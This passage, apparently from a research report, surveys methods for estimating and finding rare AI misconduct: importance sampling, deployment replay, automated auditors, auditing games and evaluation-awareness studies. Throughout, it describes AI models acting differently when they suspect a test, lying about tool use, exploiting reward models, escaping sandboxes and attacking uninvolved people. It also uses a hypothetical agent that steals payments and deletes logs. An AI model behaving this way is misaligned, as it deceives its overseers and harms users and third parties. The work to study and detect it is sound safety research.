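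The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over the answer. A larger λ keeps the copy closer to the original. The method raises λ when the effective sample size falls too low and lowers it when the weights are more even than necessary.

The researchers mainly tested whether a chosen token would appear in the 10, 30 or 50 tokens after "Once upon a time". They chose this event because they could measure its true probability without waiting for it to happen. At every step, the model gives the chosen token some probability, even if it picks another one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, so every ordinary run contributes to the measurement. For the rarest events on the smaller of their two models, this method gave reference values with an error below 1%.

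These are the results for that model, GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. The sample counts are those needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth:

| Event | Probability | Samples, naive | Samples, trained copy | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 10 to 100 in a billion | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
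| "the", "was" and "connect" within 10 tokens, in that order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three in any order | 3.7 in a million | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The last column accounts for training the copy. For single tokens with probabilities of 10 to 100 in a billion, the saving was more than 800-fold at every length and level of accuracy shown. The savings are smaller for the three-token events, partly because these events are more common, so naive sampling needs fewer samples. Estimating the event that allows any order took more samples from the trained copy than estimating the fixed-order event, even though the any-order event is three times as likely. The copy has to cover all six possible orders, and the weights become uneven if it produces one of them too rarely.

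Estimation was also harder with a larger model. For single tokens in a ten-token output, the trained copy needed about 1,445 samples on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 349 on GPT-2 Small.

The main difficulty in applying this to an agent is choosing the signal. For the office agent, a tester might reward the copy for giving a high probability to the command that transfers money. The copy would also make more legitimate transfers, which would waste some samples but do little other harm. But if the agent usually steals by emailing customers false bank details, the signal would draw the copy toward the wrong kind of theft, and the estimate would probably miss most of the risk. The effective sample size might still look adequate, because the tester can calculate it only from the answers the copy produces.

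### Searching without an altered model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, don't train or steer a copy. They take an answer, cut it at some point and have the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors answers with a more extreme score. After many repetitions, the accepted answers follow a distribution proportional to

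exp(−λ × score) × P(answer)

where λ controls how strongly the search favors extreme scores. By combining searches with different values of λ, they can recover the natural probabilities.

They demonstrated this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. They also looked for completions that the model assigned extremely high or low probabilities. They present the framework as a practical starting point for developers of large models, and argue that it can give detailed estimates even with limited computing power.

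*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports less favorable results for the method on single-token events. With 1.38 times the compute of the paper's own method, it estimated moderately common events accurately but found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The researchers argue that rewriting one answer at a time makes it hard to reach separate groups of answers that contain the target token.

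The developers of a competing method ran this test on events that their method handles well, so it does not refute the claims about readability. Readability also varies by degree, whereas a token is either present or absent. But Dorman and colleagues could check their estimates only against naive sampling, which cannot reach the extreme scores that matter most. The token test is the better guide for a failure that either happens or doesn't.

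*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also samples only from the original model. As in multilevel splitting, the method devotes more of its samples to unfinished answers that look promising. It doesn't need to multiply probability ratios, because the original model writes every token.

It is hard to recognize a promising answer before it is finished. The ideal score for a partial answer would be the probability that the event will occur, given the text so far. Before the first token, this is the probability the tester wants to know. Calculating it directly would require summing over every possible answer, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. An earlier method, *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, learns an approximate score instead, but for an event that either happens or doesn't, it needs examples of the event to learn from.

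### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even an accurate estimate for each test prompt does not cover prompts that appear only after release. Jones and colleagues forecast how high the elicitation probability of the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than the developers tested. They give each prompt the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is its elicitation probability. The score rises with p, and converting any forecast score back always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

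The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the *Gumbel* family, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. In a Gumbel distribution, the chance of a value above x is

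1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ) / β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is very nearly ε. The upper tail is therefore

P(ψ > x) ≈ exp(−(x − μ) / β)

The individual scores have a tail of the same form. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, set this probability to 1/n and take logarithms:

ψ(n) = μ + β ln n

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore raises the highest score by about the same amount, which means that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability, shrinks by about the same factor. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

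For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
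| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Each prompt told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an assistant in some field, such as sales or medicine. The model then answered two-option questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a temporary shutdown, gaining power or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

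Using between 100 and 1,000 system prompts, they forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest elicitation probability | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| The same, if no test prompt exceeded 50% | 14 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
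| Typical error in the share of prompts above 50% | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

The second row matters most in practice, because a developer who has seen a prompt above 50% does not need a forecast to know there is a problem. The Gumbel method's advantage is smaller there. It also underestimated the highest probability less often, in about 24% of cases compared with about 90% for the bell curve. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors.

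The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

Even if they do, the method can miss a sudden jump. For the office agent that steals only in the rare payment task, a test set of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of not including that task. Every elicitation probability would then be zero, leaving no trend to extend. If the other tasks had small probabilities for unrelated reasons, the forecast would extend that unrelated trend instead. The method works when the worst prompts are more extreme versions of prompts in the test set, but not when they trigger a different kind of behavior.

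When there is a trend, better estimates for each prompt can improve the forecast. Jones and colleagues often measured the probability of one specific answer because repeated sampling took a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of any answer that their judge labels harmful. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

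### From a single answer to a plan

An agent's plan to steal money is far more complicated than any event in these experiments. Wu and Hilton predicted a single token, and they point out that developers could filter out one dangerous token. They worry about behaviors that involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world, such as forming and carrying out a plan. The longest outputs in the Iterative Unalignment experiments were 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason before replying.

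An office agent might read dozens of emails, reason for thousands of tokens, find a password, make a transfer and delete the record. Every token that the agent writes, including its private reasoning, contributes a ratio to the importance weight and can make the weights less stable. The emails and tool results don't add to this instability if they depend on the agent's actions in the same way for both models, because their probabilities then cancel out. The agent could also carry out the theft in many different ways, and the three-token events suggest that covering even six variations is difficult.

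Testers would also struggle to check the result. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary runs, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. That paper avoided doing so many runs only because the probability of a token has a convenient formula, and there is no such formula for the probability of theft.

A tester can simplify the problem by estimating the probability of one step instead of a whole run. They could stop a run when the agent gains access to payments, and estimate the chance that its next command is an unauthorized transfer. If the agent acts without reasoning first, the command may be only a few dozen tokens long, which is within the range that researchers have tested. The tester would then multiply this chance by how often the agent reaches that point. This works if the agent decides when it sees the opportunity. If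 it decided earlier and spent the run creating the opportunity, the rare event is those earlier steps, and the tester again has to estimate the probability of a long sequence.

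## Searching for rare misconduct in realistic language-model tasks

A tester who can estimate the chance of one dangerous step still has to find the tasks in which an agent might take it. One way is to replay real work with a new model in place of the old one. This keeps the natural mix of tasks, so the results can forecast how often misconduct will occur. Another way is to construct scenarios that tempt the agent to misbehave. These can include situations too rare to appear in a sample of real work, but the tester won't know how often those situations arise.

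### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the replay method that OpenAI uses:

1. Draw conversations at random from the previous model's recent traffic, with identifying information removed. Choose one user message in each and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
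3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

This is still naive sampling, but from a test distribution very close to real use. The researchers tested it on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior, from lying about tools to helping with violent crime.

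They compared it with *Challenging Prompts*, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods predicted whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with each new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). Across all 27 cases, including small changes that are hard to predict, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

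The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But it had a strong and very cheap competitor, which was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviors and no better overall. It did win on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the ones a developer most needs to know about. These four forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, include some of its best and worst:

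| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real traffic. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference.

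Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misalignment the method has discovered. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, the audit found it. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so they could test discovery only once, on a fairly common behavior.

### How rare is too rare?

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The office agent misuses payments at that same rate, in 5 of every million tasks. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from. A replay of 200,000 office tasks would produce one misuse on average, and none 37% of the time.

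Discovering a kind of misconduct that nobody has listed takes more data. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its real conversations. They assumed the audit would notice any new misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. If so, it would almost certainly catch any misbehavior more common than 2.86 in 100,000 conversations, a rate that would produce about 20 cases on average. The office agent would commit about 3.5 misuses in 700,000 tasks, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.3%. The tester would need 4 million tasks to expect 20 misuses.

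Grading errors matter less in this kind of search than in an estimate. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 10,000 would raise 70 false alarms among the 700,000 tasks, alongside three or four real misuses. A person could read all 74 transcripts.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use importance sampling, which means oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward. For the office agent, a day's log of a million tasks would contain about ten with unsupervised access to payments. Replaying each of them ten times would take only 100 runs and should produce about 50 misuses. Because the log has only ten such tasks, the estimated failure rate would be uncertain by about a third, but still precise enough to show a problem.

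A harder problem is that the old model's behavior determines which situations are in the log. Suppose the old office agent never looks for passwords, while the new one would find one and then use it. The log contains no situation in which the agent has already found a password, and the simulation stops after the new agent's first reply, so it would not show the agent using one. The shield-collecting agent in Shah and colleagues' game reached a similar divergence point only through its own success. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. However, their graders looked for misbehavior within a single reply, so this result is weak evidence about plans that develop over many steps.

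Outside auditors cannot see a company's private traffic, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates still give a rough idea of which failures are common.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next step may depend on files, web pages and the results of hundreds of earlier commands. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents that OpenAI employees had used.

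On its own, the simulating model was unconvincing. When GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same run, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. That rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misaligned behavior similar to those in the original runs.

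A more capable agent may notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. The record of the original run is also less useful when the new model takes a very different path, as an agent that diverges from the intended goal may do. In that case, the simulation is least reliable for the behavior the tester is trying to find.

Replay is much more realistic than ordinary tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 also stated in its private reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, while the rate in two groups of alignment tests was between 1.2% and 26.8%. The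 rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

### Automated auditors

Building a realistic scenario by hand can take days, so researchers now have language models do it. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

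Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a search involving three models: an *auditor*, the *target* under test and a *judge*. A tester who wanted to examine the office agent would start with a *seed instruction*, a short description such as "see whether the assistant makes an unauthorized transfer when it finds that nobody is supervising the account." The search then runs as follows:

1. The auditor invents the company, writes the target's instructions and sends the first request.
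2. The target replies or calls a tool, and the auditor makes up the tool's result.
3. The auditor decides what to try next. It can continue, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point and take it in another direction.
4. When the conversation ends, the judge reads the transcript and scores it for a fixed list of traits, such as deceiving the user.

The auditor plays a role like that of an adversarial policy, but it relies on its general knowledge instead of many rounds of training against the target, so it can start finding problems immediately. If it finds none, the target may be safe, or the auditor may have failed to generate the scenarios that would expose a problem.

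Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions against each target, once with each of two auditors, and had three judges score every transcript. With only two runs per seed, a target that misbehaves in 5% of runs of a given scenario has a 90% chance of passing both. Broad audits like this one are good at finding frequent misbehavior across many situations, but much weaker at finding an unlikely action within one of them.

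In that release, the researchers also tried to make the scenarios harder to recognize as tests. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and triggered a rewrite if the message seemed implausible, and the researchers rewrote many seeds by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced spoken suspicion of being tested by a median of 47.3%. For several targets, they also reduced the rate of drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but a lower rate after such a change is not evidence of a safer model. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought the rate had probably fallen because the opportunities for misconduct now came later and among more routine material, so some targets missed or ignored them.

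An auditor can't remove every clue. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, from clues in the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. For example, an office agent with unsupervised access to payments is in a suspicious situation no matter how carefully the auditor writes the emails.

Newer versions use more real material and less invented material. Petri 3.0 includes an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in actual use, with its real instructions and tool definitions. Meridian Labs says this leaves fewer details for the auditor to get wrong. Anthropic's own audits now also use more real material. In the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, some scenarios began with copies of real user sessions, including sessions that had led to worrying behavior, according to *Automated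 Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). *Section 4a*, from the same summary, gives the audit's size as 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios.

### Investigators that keep track of how natural a prompt is

A bad response in an audit shows that the behavior is possible, but perhaps only after a request that no real user would make. The research organization Transluce trains *investigator agents* to avoid such requests. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues reward an investigator for prompts that both produce a described behavior and resemble ones people might write.

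Their *propensity bound* turns this into a lower limit on how often the behavior occurs. In simplified form, let P(x) be the natural probability of prompt x, Q(x) the probability that the investigator writes it, and f(x) the chance that the response shows the behavior. The overall rate p then satisfies

ln p ≥ Σ Q(x) × [ln f(x) + ln (P(x) / Q(x))]

The first term rewards prompts that work. The second penalizes the investigator for relying on prompts that would rarely occur naturally.

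Suppose an investigator always chooses the office agent's payment task, which has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 and leads to misuse half the time. The right-hand side is ln(0.5) + ln(0.00001), so the lower bound on the rate of misconduct is 5 in a million. If the agent also deletes audit logs half the time in another task that is just as rare, the true rate is 10 in a million. The lower bound is still correct, but importance sampling that missed the log deletions would have given 5 in a million as an estimate of the total, which would be wrong.

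The bound is only as realistic as P(x), which comes from a language model's estimate of which prompts are plausible. That estimate can indicate whether a request sounds normal, but it can't establish how often a particular company's agent encounters unsupervised payment access.

### Measuring one behavior in many scenarios

Petri searches widely for problems. Once a tester knows which behavior to study, a companion tool can measure it in more depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start with a written description of the behavior. One model works out what the description covers, a second invents scenarios, a third plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score at least 7. (Unlike the elicitation probability of a single prompt, it is an average over invented scenarios.)

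The measured rate of a behavior depends partly on how good the model that plays the user is at eliciting it, because that model keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. In one comparison, GPT-5 barely brought out a planted habit of growing more and more enthusiastic, producing a gap of about one point between the altered model and the original, compared with about six for other models. The ranking of the target models can also change. In a test for bias toward a model's own work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently the least biased of four Claude models, but the order of the other three shifted considerably with how much reasoning the evaluating model did.

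To check the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and the two agreed best on clear cases. That is reassuring for behaviors that appear in a large share of runs. But a tester looking for rare misconduct would need to know whether the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000, and 40 transcripts are too few to determine that.

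False positives are also hard to define without knowing what the target is like. In one set of scenarios, the judge reported that a Claude model had quietly done poor work on research tasks in 14% of runs, although nobody had altered the model to do so. These reports may be a mix of judging errors and real cases. The simplest way to test an auditor is to give it a model with a known fault.

### Auditing games

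In an *auditing game*, one group plants a hidden objective or habit in a model, and others try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first large one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had a model read invented documents about flaws in *reward models*, the automatic graders used in training, and trained it to exploit those flaws for higher scores. For example, the documents described graders that gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

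Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They combined conversations with the model, searches of the data and analysis of the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the comparison is weak evidence about how much access matters in general, but it is a warning for outside auditors, who usually have no more access than that team did.

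AI agents have since played the same game. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues found that a single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Another of their agents, which explored a model through many conversations, found seven of ten planted quirks.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on the same ten quirks, but with an easier task. Bloom received a description of each quirk and had to distinguish a model with the quirk from one without it. It succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found on reading the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

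These games show that auditors can find a hidden tendency that affects many conversations. Recipe requests are common, and the chocolate habit appears as soon as somebody makes one. In contrast, the office agent's misuse is possible in only 1 task in 100,000, and it happens in half of those. Researchers could make the game harder by planting a habit that appears only in a situation the auditors have to discover, then measuring how the success rate falls as that situation becomes rarer.

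### Tests for particular dangerous actions

Developers also test for particular dangerous actions, such as escaping from a sandbox. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to do this in controlled tests.

A separate test like this can reveal misconduct that is hard to see in the results of a broad audit. From its automated audit, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Such an average can be low even if the rate is high in one kind of scenario. Suppose that 10 of an audit's 1,000 scenarios offer a way out of the sandbox, and a model takes it in 4 of them. The model escapes in 40% of the scenarios where it has the chance, but these escapes add only 0.4 percentage points to its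 overall rate of misconduct. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a related limitation: context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

### From scenarios to deployment

A sandbox test estimates how often a model escapes in situations like the ones the testers built, but not how often such situations arise in use. If a model escaped in 3% of them, it would escape 300 times per million tasks if they arose in 1 task in 100, but only 3 times per million if they arose in 1 in 10,000.

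An average over different kinds of scenario may not correspond to any single situation whose frequency one could look up. Anthropic warns that absolute scores in Petri depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behavior, and calls that number "largely arbitrary." Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds to the previous 111. If an unchanged model had misbehaved in 10 of the old seeds and none of the new ones, its rate would have fallen from 9% to 5.5%.

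The scores are much more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but even those comparisons may not hold in deployment. A new model could do better on the tests but worse in deployment if the situations it handles badly are rare in the tests and common in real work.

Searching logs can uncover situations that no scenario writer thought of. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in cybersecurity tests that a partner had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that the search works on incidents of that type, though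 the scan would have missed any misconduct that left no trace of internet access.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for Mythos 5.2. The sandbox result supports this only if the model would have behaved the same way outside a test. When Anthropic released Petri 2.0, it warned that a model that recognizes a test may act more cautiously than in real use, and it acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

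## When the agent itself chooses the moment to diverge

The search methods work best on a system that does not respond to the search. An agent waiting for a chance to misbehave does respond, because its choice depends partly on whether it thinks anyone is testing it. The methods rely, in different combinations, on five assumptions:

- Testers can produce the dangerous state in a test.
- Some measurable score rises before the failure.
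- Weaker relatives of the agent fail in the same places.
- The agent acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
- Testers can recognize the failure when it happens.

No method needs all five. For example, testing the office agent on a staged payment task requires neither a warning score nor weaker relatives, but it does require the agent to treat the staged task like a real one.

### States that testers cannot fake

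Testers can easily give the office agent a fake payment account, but they would find it much harder to fake a situation in which the agent could take over its developer's servers, or one that depends on events nobody has foreseen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an extreme example, in which a deceptive AI waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't build an input that contains the solution, however many tests they run.

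The best reply is that a tester only has to reproduce what the agent observes. A language-model agent observes text and the results of its commands, and developers can copy both from real sessions. An agent that acts only on evidence nobody could fake would miss nearly every real opportunity, since ordinary opportunities don't come with such evidence. This is reassuring about an agent whose goal is to steal regularly, but less so about one that needs to succeed only once and can wait.

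### Harm without warning

The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting rely on a score that rises as a run gets closer to the rare event. If the agent works normally until it makes the transfer, no score rises beforehand, at least not one based on its outward behavior.

But the decision may be detectable inside the agent before it affects any action. The agent has to notice the opportunity and weigh it, and testers could score how strongly its reasoning or activations reflect this. They could also track the probability that the model assigns to the transfer command. If that probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the agent has moved closer to theft, though it almost certainly won't steal in that run. Testers could then use splitting to copy the runs with the highest probabilities.

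Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source for such a score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down might also be able to plan a theft that way, and the score would then have to come from its activations.

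### Weaker relatives that cooperate

The continuation approach has no useful evidence to draw on if an agent's weaker versions behave well because they are weak, as in Bostrom's story.

However, weaker agents should also be worse at hiding. An agent that wants money but misjudges when it is safe to take it will sometimes get caught, which would warn its developers before a more careful version existed. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its August 2026 risk report, citing experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

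A small experiment suggests that a model's tendency to behave differently when told it is being tested can change suddenly between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a *honeypot*, a test that offers a tempting chance to misbehave. One version of the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Adding the line lowered Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate only slightly, from 57% of runs to 53%, but lowered Claude Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but a tester who assumed that the newer model would respond like the older one would have greatly underestimated the line's effect.

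### How often models suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Nearly every method in the earlier sections relies on the agent acting the same way in tests and in use, which may not hold if the agent is aware of the test.

Reported rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the script that would grade them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

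Anthropic now looks for suspicion inside the model as well as in its text. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The table combines these scores, as given by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, with the result of a pre-deployment test in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026):

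| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts where suspicion influenced a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Cases where the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

The 96% is not directly comparable with the 43%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is or acting any differently. Considering the possibility also helps a deceptive model only if its conclusions tend to be right. If Mythos 5.2 also considered it in 96% of its real work and reached the same conclusions there, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. Judging how worrying the 96% is would therefore require the corresponding figure for real use.

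Counts based on a model's text can also be too low. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model showed signs of acting on a suspicion that it was being evaluated, with no trace of that suspicion in its written reasoning.

### Removing the suspicion

If suspecting a test makes a model behave better, removing that suspicion should make it behave worse. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behavior did increase when researchers removed evaluation awareness, and decreased when they added it. Anthropic reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing the model's internal representations associated with being in a test led to more misaligned behavior in some cases.

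These experiments can't show whether the model then behaved as it would in real use. Hua, Qin and colleagues addressed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training a model to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its code more often in tests than in deployment. They therefore knew how it would behave in each setting. When they changed its activations to suppress the belief that it was in a test, it wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had worked out this change using the model from before the training, so they didn't need to have seen the hidden behavior first.

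Suppressing an agent's belief that it is being tested is the best reply to the objection that a deceptive agent will behave well in tests. But the method requires the belief to be stored in a form that researchers can find and suppress. If behavior gets worse after suppression, the earlier test results depended on the agent's suspicion that it was being tested. If nothing changes, either the agent is well behaved or the suppression missed part of the belief.

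Agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation moved its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved it in the other.

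This may explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line mentioned a test and revealed that it measured behavior. A deceptive agent in particular would want to know what its testers are looking for. Hsu and Arnesen's result is somewhat reassuring about everyday safety decisions, but an average over common decisions could easily hide a rare one with the opposite result.

Bad behavior in a test remains informative even if the model says it thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the task, by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently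 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment. The experiments give no similar reason to trust good behavior in a test.

Testers can also exploit the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the office agent values a successful theft at 1 and getting caught at −99. It expects to gain from stealing only if it is more than 99% sure the opportunity is real. If 1 in 50 of the opportunities it sees is a fake that it can't tell from the others, it can be only 98% sure, so it should never steal. This protects the company, but it doesn't reveal the agent's goal, because the agent also leaves the fake money alone. The method also fails if the agent values one success enough to take the risk.

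### Failures that look like good work

A search can't count a failure that nobody recognizes. An agent could add a subtle security flaw to a program, or give slightly worse advice than it could have, and a grader might score both as good work.

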